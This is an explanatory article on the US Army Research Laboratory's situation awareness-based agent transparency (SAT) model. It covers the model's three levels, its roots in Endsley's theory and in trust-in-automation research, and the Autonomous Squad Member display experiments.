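# The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model and its three levels

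## Situation awareness, trust in automation and the problem the Army set out to solve

The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model is a guide to what an autonomous machine should show the person who works with it. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published it in April 2014. They sorted the information into three levels: the machine's current actions and goals, the reasoning behind them, and its predictions, including how certain they are. An "agent" is software or a robot that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues goals with some independence. The "operator" is the person who supervises, directs or works beside it. Agent transparency is how well an interface lets the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model comes from military robotics, but people who work on automated cars and explainable AI have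 since adopted it.

A soldier might be on foot patrol with a small robot that carries the squad's water and ammunition. If the robot turns left toward a line of trees halfway to the rally point, and nothing on the soldier's screen explains the turn, the soldier can't tell whether the robot detected soft ground ahead or a sensor failed. The soldier should let the robot continue if it is avoiding soft ground, but someone should stop it if a sensor has failed. To decide, the soldier needs to know where the robot is going, why it turned, and whether the water will still arrive on time.

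Unmanned aircraft cause similar trouble when the radio link drops and the vehicle switches to a pre-programmed route. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the report that introduced the model, describes a map display for this situation, borrowed from two interface designers. A large red X marks where the link failed, and a dashed line shows where the vehicle had been going. Another dashed line, with an arrow, shows the route it has switched to, and a solid circle marks where it will go once the link returns. An operator who sees only an icon turn away from its target has to guess all of this.

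### Endsley's theory of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer who had worked on military aviation, published the theory that the Army team built on. In her theory, situation awareness has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of the situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is working out what they will do in the near future.

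At the level of perception, the soldier notices that the robot is forty metres left of the route, its battery reads 35 percent, and there is standing water in the field ahead. At the level of comprehension, the soldier understands that the robot is going round the wet ground and that the detour is using charge it will need later. At the level of projection, the soldier predicts that at its present pace the robot will reach the rally point ten minutes after the squad, with too little battery for the trip back. The soldier can then decide whether to wait, send someone to fetch the water or call the robot back.

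The levels build on each other. Someone who never noticed the wet field will struggle to make sense of the turn, and someone who misreads the turn will probably predict the wrong arrival time. Endsley's levels describe what is in a person's head. Putting information on a screen does not guarantee awareness of it, because a tired soldier can miss a battery gauge in plain view.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work with AI systems, cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, including some in military operations and aviation. That count does not show how many studies looked for a link and found none. Still, operators probably supervise a machine better when they know what it is doing.

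The review committee also wants people to have situation awareness of the AI system itself, including its status, its current and projected performance, and the information it has. One reason is that people and machines use different sensors and interpret the world differently, so their pictures of the situation can easily differ. For example, a soldier may see a green field where the robot's software registers ground too soft for its wheels.

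### Beliefs, desires, intentions and the 3Ps

Endsley's theory is about the person, but a designer deciding what a soldier should know about a robot also needs an account of what goes on inside the robot. For this, Chen and colleagues drew on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework for designing software agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the framework through the example of managing arriving aircraft, for which Rao and Georgeff were testing a system at Sydney airport.

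The three words sound psychological, but they name parts of a program:

- **Beliefs** are stored information about the likely state of the world, which the program updates after each sensor reading. They can be as plain as a variable or a database. At the airport they include the wind, which the program has only as spot readings from some of the aircraft.
- **Desires** are the objectives and their priorities. They can conflict: the program may have to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also maximising the number of landings, and perhaps no schedule does all of that.
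- **Intentions** are the course of action the program has currently settled on, such as a particular landing sequence.

Rao and Georgeff represent intentions separately from beliefs and desires because the world changes while the program is computing, and changes again while the aircraft are flying the plan. If the program worked out the best action from its beliefs and desires at every step, it would use time it needs for acting, and its answer might be out of date when it arrived. But if it never reconsidered, it would carry on with a plan after the reasons for it had gone. So they have the program store its chosen plan, keep to it by default, and reconsider only when something potentially significant changes.

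Designers choose how firmly an agent commits to its plan. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the plan. A "single-minded" agent accepts new beliefs and drops the plan if they undermine it. An "open-minded" agent also drops the plan when its desires change.

The robot may have turned because of a new belief (the ground ahead is soft) or a change in its priorities (saving battery now outranks speed). The soldier can correct a wrong belief, but telling the robot about the ground won't help if its priorities are wrong for this mission. A map that showed only the new route would display the robot's intention but not the beliefs and priorities that produced it.

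The other source is human factors researcher John Lee's 3Ps: purpose, process and performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe these as the kinds of information people need to keep their trust at an appropriate level. Chen and colleagues illustrate each with an unmanned vehicle. Purpose covers what the automation is for and whether people are using it as its designer intended, so the operator should know that the vehicle is currently looking for threats along a route. Process covers how the automation works and whether that method suits the task. Some vehicles only monitor an area, while others identify threats within a certain distance, and an operator who confuses the two will expect warnings that the vehicle doesn't give. Performance covers reliability, predictability and capability. For example, the vehicle may be unreliable on certain terrain but mark threats accurately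 with a laser pointer.

In a 2012 workshop talk, Lee proposed that designers show the operator all three, together with their history. Lee wanted the information simplified, for example into a single integrated graphic, because each item on a screen gives the operator more to process.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the resulting behavior. The two often go together, but an operator can trust an autopilot and not have time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on an agent.

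In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied the standard terms for two ways reliance can go wrong: misuse, which is relying on automation when it is inadequate for the task, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

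Chen and colleagues trace misuse to complacency. Operators who trust a system too much stop monitoring it properly. They then miss problems it did not flag, or follow its advice despite signs that the advice is wrong. Chen and colleagues think disuse comes mostly from too many false alarms.

The remedy for both is calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A soldier who trusts a robot that is right 60 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions, since a robot can be good at driving and bad at spotting threats.

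A transparent display should therefore not simply make people trust the agent more. Chen and colleagues state that trust should fall if the display makes clear that the agent is unreliable. They list the possible outcomes when an operator responds to an agent's proposal, and label them with terms from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no decisions.

| Agent's proposal | Operator's response | Outcome | Trust | Signal detection term |
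|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Correct | Overrides | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides and fixes it | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides but gets it wrong | Error | Error | Error |

A good display should raise the rates of both proper use and proper disuse. Measuring both is a more demanding test than asking people whether they like the agent, because an operator who accepts everything will score perfectly on the correct proposals and fail on all the wrong ones. The column on trust is less reliable, because Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour, and an operator might accept a bad plan because time was short rather than because they overtrusted the agent.

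### How researchers measure awareness and workload

People can't reliably report what they have failed to notice, so Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation, such as where the robot is, why it turned and when it will arrive. The score is how well the answers match what was true in the simulation. The pauses could disrupt the task. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley ran two studies on the validity and intrusiveness of this kind of questioning and concluded that it did not intrude on people's normal behaviour.

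A SAGAT score depends on which questions are asked. If one group's display shows the robot's arrival time and another group's does not, a question about arrival time partly tests whether people can read the answer off the screen. That is worth knowing, but a correct answer is then weaker evidence that they understand the robot.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much a task demanded of their attention (demand), how much attention they had to give (supply), and how well they understood what was going on (understanding). They do this after the task, and the usual score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. SART is inexpensive and doesn't interrupt the task, but people who missed an important event may not know it and will still rate their understanding as excellent.

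Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, normally from 0 to 100. Workload matters here because showing the operator more information could give them more work. Chen and colleagues expected this, though they thought the agent could offset some of the extra work by doing difficult calculations for the operator.

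Finally, researchers need to express how large an effect is. Many use eta squared (η²), which is the share of the variation in scores that goes with the experimental condition:

η² = variation between conditions ÷ total variation

An η² of .06 means that the display people used accounts for 6 percent of the variation in their scores. The rest comes from everything else, such as differences in skill and luck. By convention, .01 is a small effect, .06 medium and .14 large. For two groups of equal size, .06 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between their averages. Many papers report *partial* eta squared, which leaves the variation due to the experiment's other factors out of the total, so it can be larger than η² for the same data.

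### The Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the military was underusing proven functions such as automated landing and path planning. One of the barriers it listed was operators' lack of trust that an unmanned system would do what it was supposed to. The board also blamed poor design, weak coordination between the services, and the military's rush to send systems into combat without enough training. It was unimpressed by the many studies that rank machines by "levels of autonomy", which in its view drew attention to the computer and away from the collaboration between the computer and its operator.

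In June 2013 the Defense Department announced the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative. It had picked seven projects from more than 50 proposals and expected to spend about $45 million on them over three years (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The money was for the department's own researchers. The aims included lower operating costs and less mental load on operators and supervisors, and a spokeswoman said the projects did not include research on autonomous weapons (Cronk, 2013, *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy*). In early 2016 the Army Research Laboratory was taking part in six of the projects (McNally, 2016, *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*).

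Two of the projects were the first to apply the SAT model: the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies infantry, and IMPACT, in which a single operator directs several unmanned vehicles with the help of planning software. By 2015, calibrated trust was an official goal of the department's wider research on people and autonomous systems. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry, tied calibrated trust to transparency about what an agent is doing and why.

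Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the laboratory, developed the model with Michael Boyce, Julia Wright and Michael Barnes, also of the laboratory, and Katelyn Procci and Andre Garcia of the University of Central Florida. Their report covers work from September 2013 to April 2014. It contains a theory, a review of earlier research and sketches of displays for the two projects, but no experiment on the model. Chen and colleagues called for follow-up studies to compare transparent displays, test them in several domains and measure their effects on workload.

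## The 2014 model and what each level contains

Chen and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", so it is a property of the display, not of the agent's software. A complicated robot can therefore be more transparent than one that follows a dozen simple rules, if its display makes its behaviour understandable while the simpler robot's display shows only a dot moving on a map.

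The three levels sort the information that such a display needs. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, summarized each level as a question. Level 1 is what is going on and what the agent is trying to achieve, Level 2 is why the agent is doing it, and Level 3 is what the operator should expect to happen.

### Level 1: what the agent is doing and wants

Level 1 contains the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reproduces the model's original diagram, whose headings also place the agent's progress and performance at this level. In the terms of the belief-desire-intention framework, Level 1 covers desires and intentions, and Level 2 covers beliefs.

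The usual display is an overhead map with the agent's route drawn on it. In FLEX-IT, a prototype control station for unmanned vehicles, routes under consideration appear as dashed lines and turn solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can therefore tell a suggestion from an order the vehicle is already carrying out.

Chen and colleagues describe two uses of Level 1 for the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot that accompanies infantry. The robot breaks the soldier's instruction into tasks and displays them, so the soldier can check that it has interpreted the order correctly. During the mission, it also shows which goals it has completed. As long as the robot's actions match the soldier's intent, the soldier only has to monitor it. If they don't match, the soldier should be able to spot the problem early.

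IMPACT, the project with one operator and several vehicles, needs to show more information on the screen. The operator or the software picks a "play", a ready-made template for a common manoeuvre that the operator can start with a short, often spoken command. Level 1 covers the goal of the play, each vehicle's part in it, the basic routes, and the vehicles' fuel, speed and altitude. It also includes weather reports, sensor feeds and known threats, so that the operator can compare them with the plan and check whether the software used correct information. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing each quantity against its limits, for example as remaining fuel out of a full tank, so that the operator doesn't have to remember what a normal reading is.

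Level 1 matters even if it looks basic, because *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review of the field, attributes a large share of situation awareness problems to people failing to perceive information that the interface didn't present clearly.

A proposed route belongs to Level 1, even though the agent has not driven it yet, because Level 1 includes what the agent intends to do but not what it expects to happen as a result. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which also starts from Endsley, puts goals at Level 2 and planned actions at Level 3, so a Level 1 display in that scheme would contain less than one in the Army's.

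### Level 2: why the agent is doing it

Level 2 contains the agent's reasoning and the constraints and affordances it considered. An affordance is something in the surroundings that makes an action possible or easier, such as a ridge that hides a vehicle. Chen and colleagues include limited resources, feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives and past performance at this level.

Operators most need the software's reasons when a proposal looks wrong, such as when it sends a distant vehicle to a target and leaves a closer one idle. Chen and colleagues borrow a display for this case from Kilgore and Voshell, the interface designers whose map of a lost radio link they also use. Vehicles that could arrive sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can see that the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment without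 opening a page of specifications for each one.

Kilgore and Voshell's fuel display works in a similar way. A grid of squares represents a full tank. Each plan takes up a block of squares in its own colour, and the blocks appear in the order the vehicle will carry out the plans. Grey squares are the reserve. A red line marks the level at which standing orders require the vehicle to refuel. When the operator considers an additional task, the fuel it would need appears as new highlighted squares, and any below the line turn bright red. The operator can then see that a proposed detour would force a refuelling stop, which may be why the agent avoided the detour.

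Chen and colleagues are wary of putting the same figures in a menu, because the numbers disappear when the operator moves the cursor away. The operator then has to remember them while looking at the next vehicle.

For the squad robot, the reasons appear as icons on a satellite view of the possible routes. A hazard icon might mark rough ground where the robot could overheat. A green eye marks an affordance, in this case a clear line of sight for the robot. A third type of icon marks a need. For example, a blue cell tower shows where the robot lacks information about signal strength. Chen and colleagues compare identifying such gaps to metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. A robot that must find cover from enemy fire but has no data on the terrain should notify the operator that the data are missing. That could be as useful as any reason it gives for its route, since the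 soldier may be able to see the terrain directly.

It is easier for a system to give a reason than to show its reasoning. Cha and colleagues give the example of a phone that suggests a new route because of an accident ahead. The driver learns why the route changed, but not how the software weighed time against distance. They also describe an interface by Shaikh and Goodrich that shows such a trade-off for a robot. Red stands for "quickly", green for "stealthily" and blue for "safely", and the operator mixes the colours on a palette to set how much each should count in the robot's path. In a preference study of several designs, users found the palette the most appealing and the easiest to use.

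### Level 3: what the agent expects to happen

Level 3 contains the agent's projections, which cover the predicted consequences of its plan, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are. In IMPACT, this includes the time needed to complete each objective, the plan's limitations and its probability of success. Chen and colleagues suggest a timeline with one row per vehicle and bars sized to the length of each task, which would also show when a vehicle is free. On the map, margins around a projected path can represent uncertainty, with a wider margin meaning that the vehicle could stray farther from the path.

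The squad robot bases its projections on how fast it has used its resources so far and what remains of the mission. The planned display uses triangles to show which quantities are rising or falling, and colour to show the overall state of the system.

A projection's accuracy depends on the information behind it. For example, a plan based on an old weather report may be out of date before the vehicle leaves. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend colour-coding each factor behind a projection, with green for a fully reliable source, yellow for a semi-reliable one and red for one whose reliability has deteriorated. They take this idea from Rovira and colleagues. The factors are Level 2 information, and their reliability is Level 3.

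Uncertainty is the hardest part to display, because people misread probabilities. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same increase expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. The report cites research by Erev and colleagues in which people sometimes made worse bets on basketball games with numerical probabilities than with verbal cues. Pictures often work better. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an icon stood for something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). Those who saw only degraded icons identified them better than those who also saw the probabilities.

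Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the literature does not settle how best to represent uncertainty, but they use it to suggest that designers consider ranges in place of single probabilities, prefer graphics to numbers and train operators to interpret extreme values. For military use, they recommend showing the chance that the mission succeeds rather than the chance that it fails, because people who are thinking about losses tend to gamble, and will risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain one now. The same research found that wording everything as success also influences people, making them favour the safe option. An operator who reads "80 percent chance of arrival" may therefore choose differently from one who reads "20 percent chance of loss".

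More Level 3 information does not always help. Bass and colleagues tested displays for automated air traffic control and found that colours and symbols showing the uncertainty around each aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability, even when the display also showed the logic behind the probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues also have doubts about an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trust, because operators would have to memorise too many combinations, some of which differ only in a small detail.

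The model specifies what a display should contain and leaves its appearance to the designer. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, found the model effective for organising information requirements but wrote that moving from theory to an actual design "is not an easy task". The 2014 examples suggest why. In one, a large icon means that a vehicle will arrive soon, in another it means that the vehicle suits the plan, and in the squad robot's display a small icon can mean that the information is uncertain. Each works by itself, but if a designer combined them, the operator could not tell whether a small icon meant that the vehicle was slow, that it was unsuitable for the plan, or that the information was uncertain.

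### What the model takes from Endsley and what it changes

The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection in order. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) explain in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that Level 1 information assists the operator's perception of the agent's actions, Level 2 assists comprehension and Level 3 assists projection.

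Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, so they don't always match the Army's levels, which describe what an interface supplies. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* points out that people who know a task well can often predict what an agent will do from its visible actions alone. For them, a Level 1 display may be enough to support projection.

The Army's model is also narrower than Endsley's theory. It covers the agent's task, its logic and the outcomes it predicts, rather than awareness of the whole situation. A soldier could understand a robot perfectly and still not know about an enemy patrol that its sensors have missed.

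The SAT levels, unlike Endsley's, don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues treat them as different aspects of transparency, not all of which may be necessary, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later call them "independent". In the 2014 example, an operator making a decision under time pressure may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3). Designers can therefore leave some information out, which matters on a small screen strapped to a soldier's body armour.

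The main addition to Endsley's model is uncertainty. Cha and colleagues state that including it in Level 3 goes beyond Endsley's original conception. A forecast of the robot's arrival could meet Endsley's description of projection without giving a margin of error, but in the Army's model the operator should also see the margin.

### From transparency to correct use

Chen and colleagues predict that the right information in the interface will make the agent more transparent, so the operator will understand how reliable it is. They expect the operator's trust to then match that reliability, leading to better decisions about when to use the agent and, in turn, better performance.

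Trust should be high if the agent is perfectly reliable, moderate if it is somewhat unreliable, and low if it is unreliable. The chain therefore does not require trust to rise, and a display that increased trust equally in reliable and unreliable robots would have failed.

A year later, Boyce and colleagues at the same laboratory, a team that included two of the 2014 authors, hypothesised instead that more transparency would raise operators' trust. A rise in trust is much easier to measure, because it takes only one questionnaire before the task and another after it. But if the agent's reliability never changes during the experiment, a rise could be better calibration or overtrust, and the questionnaires can't show which. To test the 2014 prediction, experimenters need an agent that is sometimes wrong and a record of what operators did on those occasions.

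Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that people may trust a less reliable agent more when it reveals its uncertainty, because they learn that it can detect its limits. This is compatible with the 2014 prediction if the operator distrusts the doubtful proposals but trusts the agent's warnings about them. A single question about "trust in the agent" would combine these two judgments.

The outcomes listed in the 2014 paper, from proper use to misuse, measure what it calls compliance, or whether the operator goes along with the agent's proposal. The paper treats reliance separately and defines it unusually, by the number of sources the operator consults. An operator who looks only at the agent's display but seldom follows its advice has high reliance and low compliance. An operator who also reads intelligence reports and then adopts the agent's plan with few changes has low reliance and high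 compliance.

The list omits the case where an operator replaces a sound plan with another that is just as good. This hardly matters for an alarm that is either right or wrong, but it matters more for a choice between routes, where several answers may be acceptable and the best one can depend on how much the unit values speed.

Chen and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They argue for the chain from earlier literature, some of which supports particular links. Neyedli and colleagues found that people relied on automation more appropriately when the display revealed its reliability. Rovira and colleagues found that high task demand hurt performance less when reliability was colour-coded. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies of ecological interface design, the approach behind Kilgore and Voshell's icons, which turns abstract quantities into visible features such as size or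 thickness. Those displays helped people understand automation and predict its behaviour. These findings make it plausible that good displays improve decisions, but they do not show that the three levels are the right way to divide the information, because none of the studies compared displays built on the levels.

Some benefits of transparency don't depend on a change in trust. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that has considered constraints x, y and z when it makes a plan. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z doesn't matter, and tells the agent to ignore it. If the agent hadn't shown its reasoning, the operator might never have noticed that the plan was worse than it needed to be. The plan improves even though the operator's overall trust in the agent may not change.

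### A worked example: two routes to an outpost

In this fictional example, a supply robot is at a depot at 13:00 with 40 litres of water for an outpost. It can take a short route across an open field or a long route along a stream bed under trees. The robot proposes the long route, and its operator has to accept or override the proposal.

| Information on the display | SAT level |
|---|---|
| The robot is at the depot with 70 percent battery and 40 litres of water | 1 |
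| Its goal is to reach the outpost by 14:00 | 1 |
| It proposes the long route along the stream bed | 1 |
| An unidentified drone flew over the open field at 07:00 | 2 |
| The short route has no cover for 15 minutes; trees hide the long route | 2 |
| Staying hidden outranks speed if the water still arrives by 14:00 | 2 |
| The battery must not fall below 20 percent | 2 |
| Long route: arrival at 13:50 with 25 percent battery; 95 percent chance of arrival (range 90 to 98) | 3 |
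| Short route: arrival at 13:25 with 50 percent battery; 80 percent chance of arrival (range 60 to 95) | 3 |
| One input to the forecasts is yellow, or semi-reliable | 3 |

Information about the battery appears at every level. Its present charge is part of the robot's state, the 20 percent minimum is a constraint on the plan, and the charge on arrival is a projection. A designer therefore has to decide what the operator needs to know about the battery before assigning it to a level.

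If the designer removes Level 2, the operator can still make several decisions. The proposal appears acceptable because the long route meets the deadline. The robot will arrive with only 5 points of charge above its usual minimum, though the display no longer mentions that minimum. The operator can also ask the outpost to have a charged battery ready.

The operator can also weigh speed against risk. Leaving aside the cost of a lost robot, the short route is the better choice if

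0.80 × value of water at 13:25 > 0.95 × value of water at 13:50

Dividing 0.95 by 0.80 gives about 1.19, so early delivery has to be worth at least 19 percent more than late delivery for the short route to be the better choice. If a soldier at the outpost has heatstroke, early delivery is probably worth that much, and the operator should override the robot. Otherwise it is worth taking 25 minutes longer to cut the chance of failure from 20 percent to 5 percent. The operator can make this decision without knowing why the short route is dangerous.

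But the operator may know that the drone belonged to a friendly unit. With Level 2 on the screen, the operator can see that the robot treated the drone as a possible threat and realize that the 80 percent figure is therefore too low. The operator can then send the robot across the field, and the water arrives 25 minutes sooner. Without Level 2, the operator sees a poor forecast and a yellow mark against an unnamed input, and the screen doesn't show that the drone affected the forecast.

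Some mistakes are visible anyway. An operator who knows that the stream flooded overnight can spot the problem from the proposed route on the map. But the operator still can't tell whether the 95 percent chance of arrival already allows for the flood. A list of the constraints the robot considered would show whether it does.

Levels 1 and 3 are therefore enough when the forecasts are sound, or when the operator lacks the time or extra knowledge to check them. They are least adequate when the operator knows something important that the agent doesn't, and such knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a person supervise the agent.

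The Army's later experiments did not test this shortcut directly. In the squad robot and IMPACT studies that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review, the experimenters added the levels in order, so every display with Level 3 information also had Level 2. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a more recent experiment on choosing between unmanned vehicles, compared a display at roughly Level 1 with one that combined all three levels.

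## Experiments with a robot that accompanies infantry

Researchers on the Army's Autonomous Squad Member project ran three studies to test whether showing more of the model's levels helps the person reading the display. In the first, 45 students got no reliable benefit from the extra information. In the second, people understood the robot better and trusted it more when the display included its predictions. In the third, the robot's occasional mistakes changed people's opinion of it much more than its explanations did.

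### The robot and its icons

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a small ground vehicle that carries supplies and finds its own way to a rally point alongside soldiers on foot. All three studies used a simulated version. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the robot's software ranks competing "motivators", such as completing the current mission and staying able to carry out later ones. It bases the ranking on the robot's surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what the squad seems to be doing. It then picks an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how the action will affect the robot's resources.

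For example, a fallen tree might block the path. Climbing over it could save ten minutes compared with a detour but strain the motors. The robot should climb if its top priority is saving time and go around if its top priority is conserving its resources.

The robot also has to work out what the soldiers are doing, because they won't stop to type updates under fire. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes software that does this partly by overhearing them. When a soldier calls out "Man down" in the demonstration, the program produces two possible explanations, that someone has just been shot or that someone was injured earlier and the soldier is only now mentioning it. It then compares the squad's recent actions with a library of known plans. After a soldier takes cover behind a tree, it correctly concludes that two members of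 the squad have stopped investigating a route and are responding to a sniper.

The robot was supposed to choose its own goal in response, but most of that component was still future work in 2015, and the robot's goal never changed in the demonstration. Experimenters can test the display without the finished software by scripting the robot's behaviour. The demonstration shows why a soldier might want to see how the robot interprets the squad as well as the terrain. If the robot has misinterpreted a shout, its next move could be consistent with that interpretation and still be wrong.

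The later ASM displays therefore show what the robot infers the squad is doing. They also have an "at a glance" module in the upper left corner, which uses icons to show the robot's plan, its top motivator and the outcome it predicts. The designers tested the icons on users beforehand. A soldier should be able to understand the module with a quick look down, without reading sentences.

### The first experiment

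Boyce and colleagues ran their experiment before the module existed. Their 45 participants were college students with an average age of 21, who earned $15 an hour and were randomly divided into three groups of 15. After about 45 minutes of training, each student watched a vehicle icon follow a fixed path across a map in six scenarios and answered questions about it.

The first group saw only the robot's current status. Four icons, for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication, turned green, yellow or red during the mission. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map. Red zones marked possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain, and green zones marked supporting fire, clear communication or easy ground. The third group also saw a second set of icons, which showed the robot's predicted resources at the end of the route, and uncertain zones appeared fainter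 on their map.

They expected awareness, trust and workload all to rise as the display showed more.

| Average score | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task (maximum 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task (maximum 77) | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
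| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

On the four questions that every group could answer, the groups had almost the same average scores, though the group with the fullest display scored slightly lower than the others. A test of all four scores together still found a significant difference between the groups (p = .014, η² = .37). This is possible because the test also detects differences in the pattern of answers. The status-only group was best at naming the resources that were currently green (92 percent, against 86 and 87 for the other groups), and the group with zones was best at saying which resources had dropped most recently (87 percent, against 79 and 76). None of the differences on individual questions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

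Boyce and colleagues call this partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level. That seems generous, since the overall averages didn't rise.

The groups scored very differently on the question of why the resources fell, but the researchers left it out of the three-way comparison because the status-only display didn't show the zones. The right answer for that group would have been "I don't know", so their low score is weak evidence of how well they understood the information they had. It does show a practical weakness of the status-only display, because a soldier who sees only a battery icon turn yellow has to guess the cause. The two groups that did see the zones did not differ significantly on six of the questions (p = .978).

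The trust result is also weak. On one questionnaire, trust rose by about 3.5 points in the group with zones and fell slightly in the other two, a pattern that just reached significance (p = .045). But follow-up comparisons between the groups were not significant, and neither were the results of a second trust questionnaire that students also completed before and after the task (p = .677). The group with the fullest display started with the highest trust and finished with almost the same score as the group with zones. Workload and usability did not differ significantly either.

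At the end, the researchers asked participants which parts of the display they had used or found useful, and the answers may be the most useful result. In the status-only group, 14 of the 15 named the status icons, and in the group with zones, 11 named the zones. In the group that saw everything, 12 named the status icons, only three named the zones, and nobody mentioned the projections or the uncertainty markings.

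These students may have had more on the screen than they could use, so they went back to its simplest part. Boyce and colleagues also suspected that the icons for projected resources looked too much like those for current resources, and suggested making them less similar. If they were right about the icons, the experiment tested a display that was hard to read, and it can't show whether people would benefit from a clear version of the same information.

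The groups were also small, with 15 people in each, so a comparison between two groups would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. Boyce and colleagues recommended treating the study as a pilot and suggested that each person use every display in future studies.

### Four displays compared

The next experiment followed that suggestion. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) and *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) both report on four displays based on the SAT model. The Army later counted only three studies in the whole project, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment, or overlapping data from it, and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

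Sixty people each watched the robot's display while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. The robot travelled along a route with obstacles and reacted to each one, and the researchers then asked SAGAT-style questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next. The researchers varied the order of the four displays, and everyone used all of them. Because someone who is unusually observant or trusting brings those traits to every display, this comparison is more sensitive than the one in the first experiment.

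Each display kept everything from the one before it:

| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's location, goal and remaining resources; what it had detected around it; its view of the squad; the strongest current influence on its reasoning |
| 1+2 | An icon for the top motivator behind its actions, such as time or resources |
| 1+2+3 | An icon for the predicted outcome, with one to three red blocks for low, moderate or severe use of resources; the expected time to its destination |
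| 1+2+3+U | Half-transparent blocks for resources it might use; shaded areas around hazards and events whose position was uncertain |

The details of the blocks come from Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, a review for Australia's defence science agency. One solid block beside one half-transparent block, for example, means that the robot is certain to use a few resources and may use a moderate amount. The same pair of blocks therefore shows both a forecast and the doubt about it, without any numbers. (The "strongest influence" in the first row arguably belongs at Level 2.)

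People understood the reasons for the robot's actions better with the 1+2+3 display than with 1+2. They also predicted its future state better with 1+2+3 than with either of the simpler displays. Their perception of its current state did not differ significantly between displays, which makes sense because all four showed it.

The sizes of these gains are a little unclear. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give two values of η², .061 and .066, in one sentence about comprehension. The first follows the word "comprehension" and the second follows the name of the 1+2 display, but a display can't have an effect size by itself. The second value probably belongs to the result for prediction, which appears in the next sentence without an effect size. Both effects are medium-sized either way.

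The gain in prediction is less surprising than the gain in comprehension, because the 1+2+3 display showed expected resource use and arrival time. The motivator icon was already on the 1+2 display, so people understood the robot's reasons better because the 1+2+3 display added the robot's predictions.

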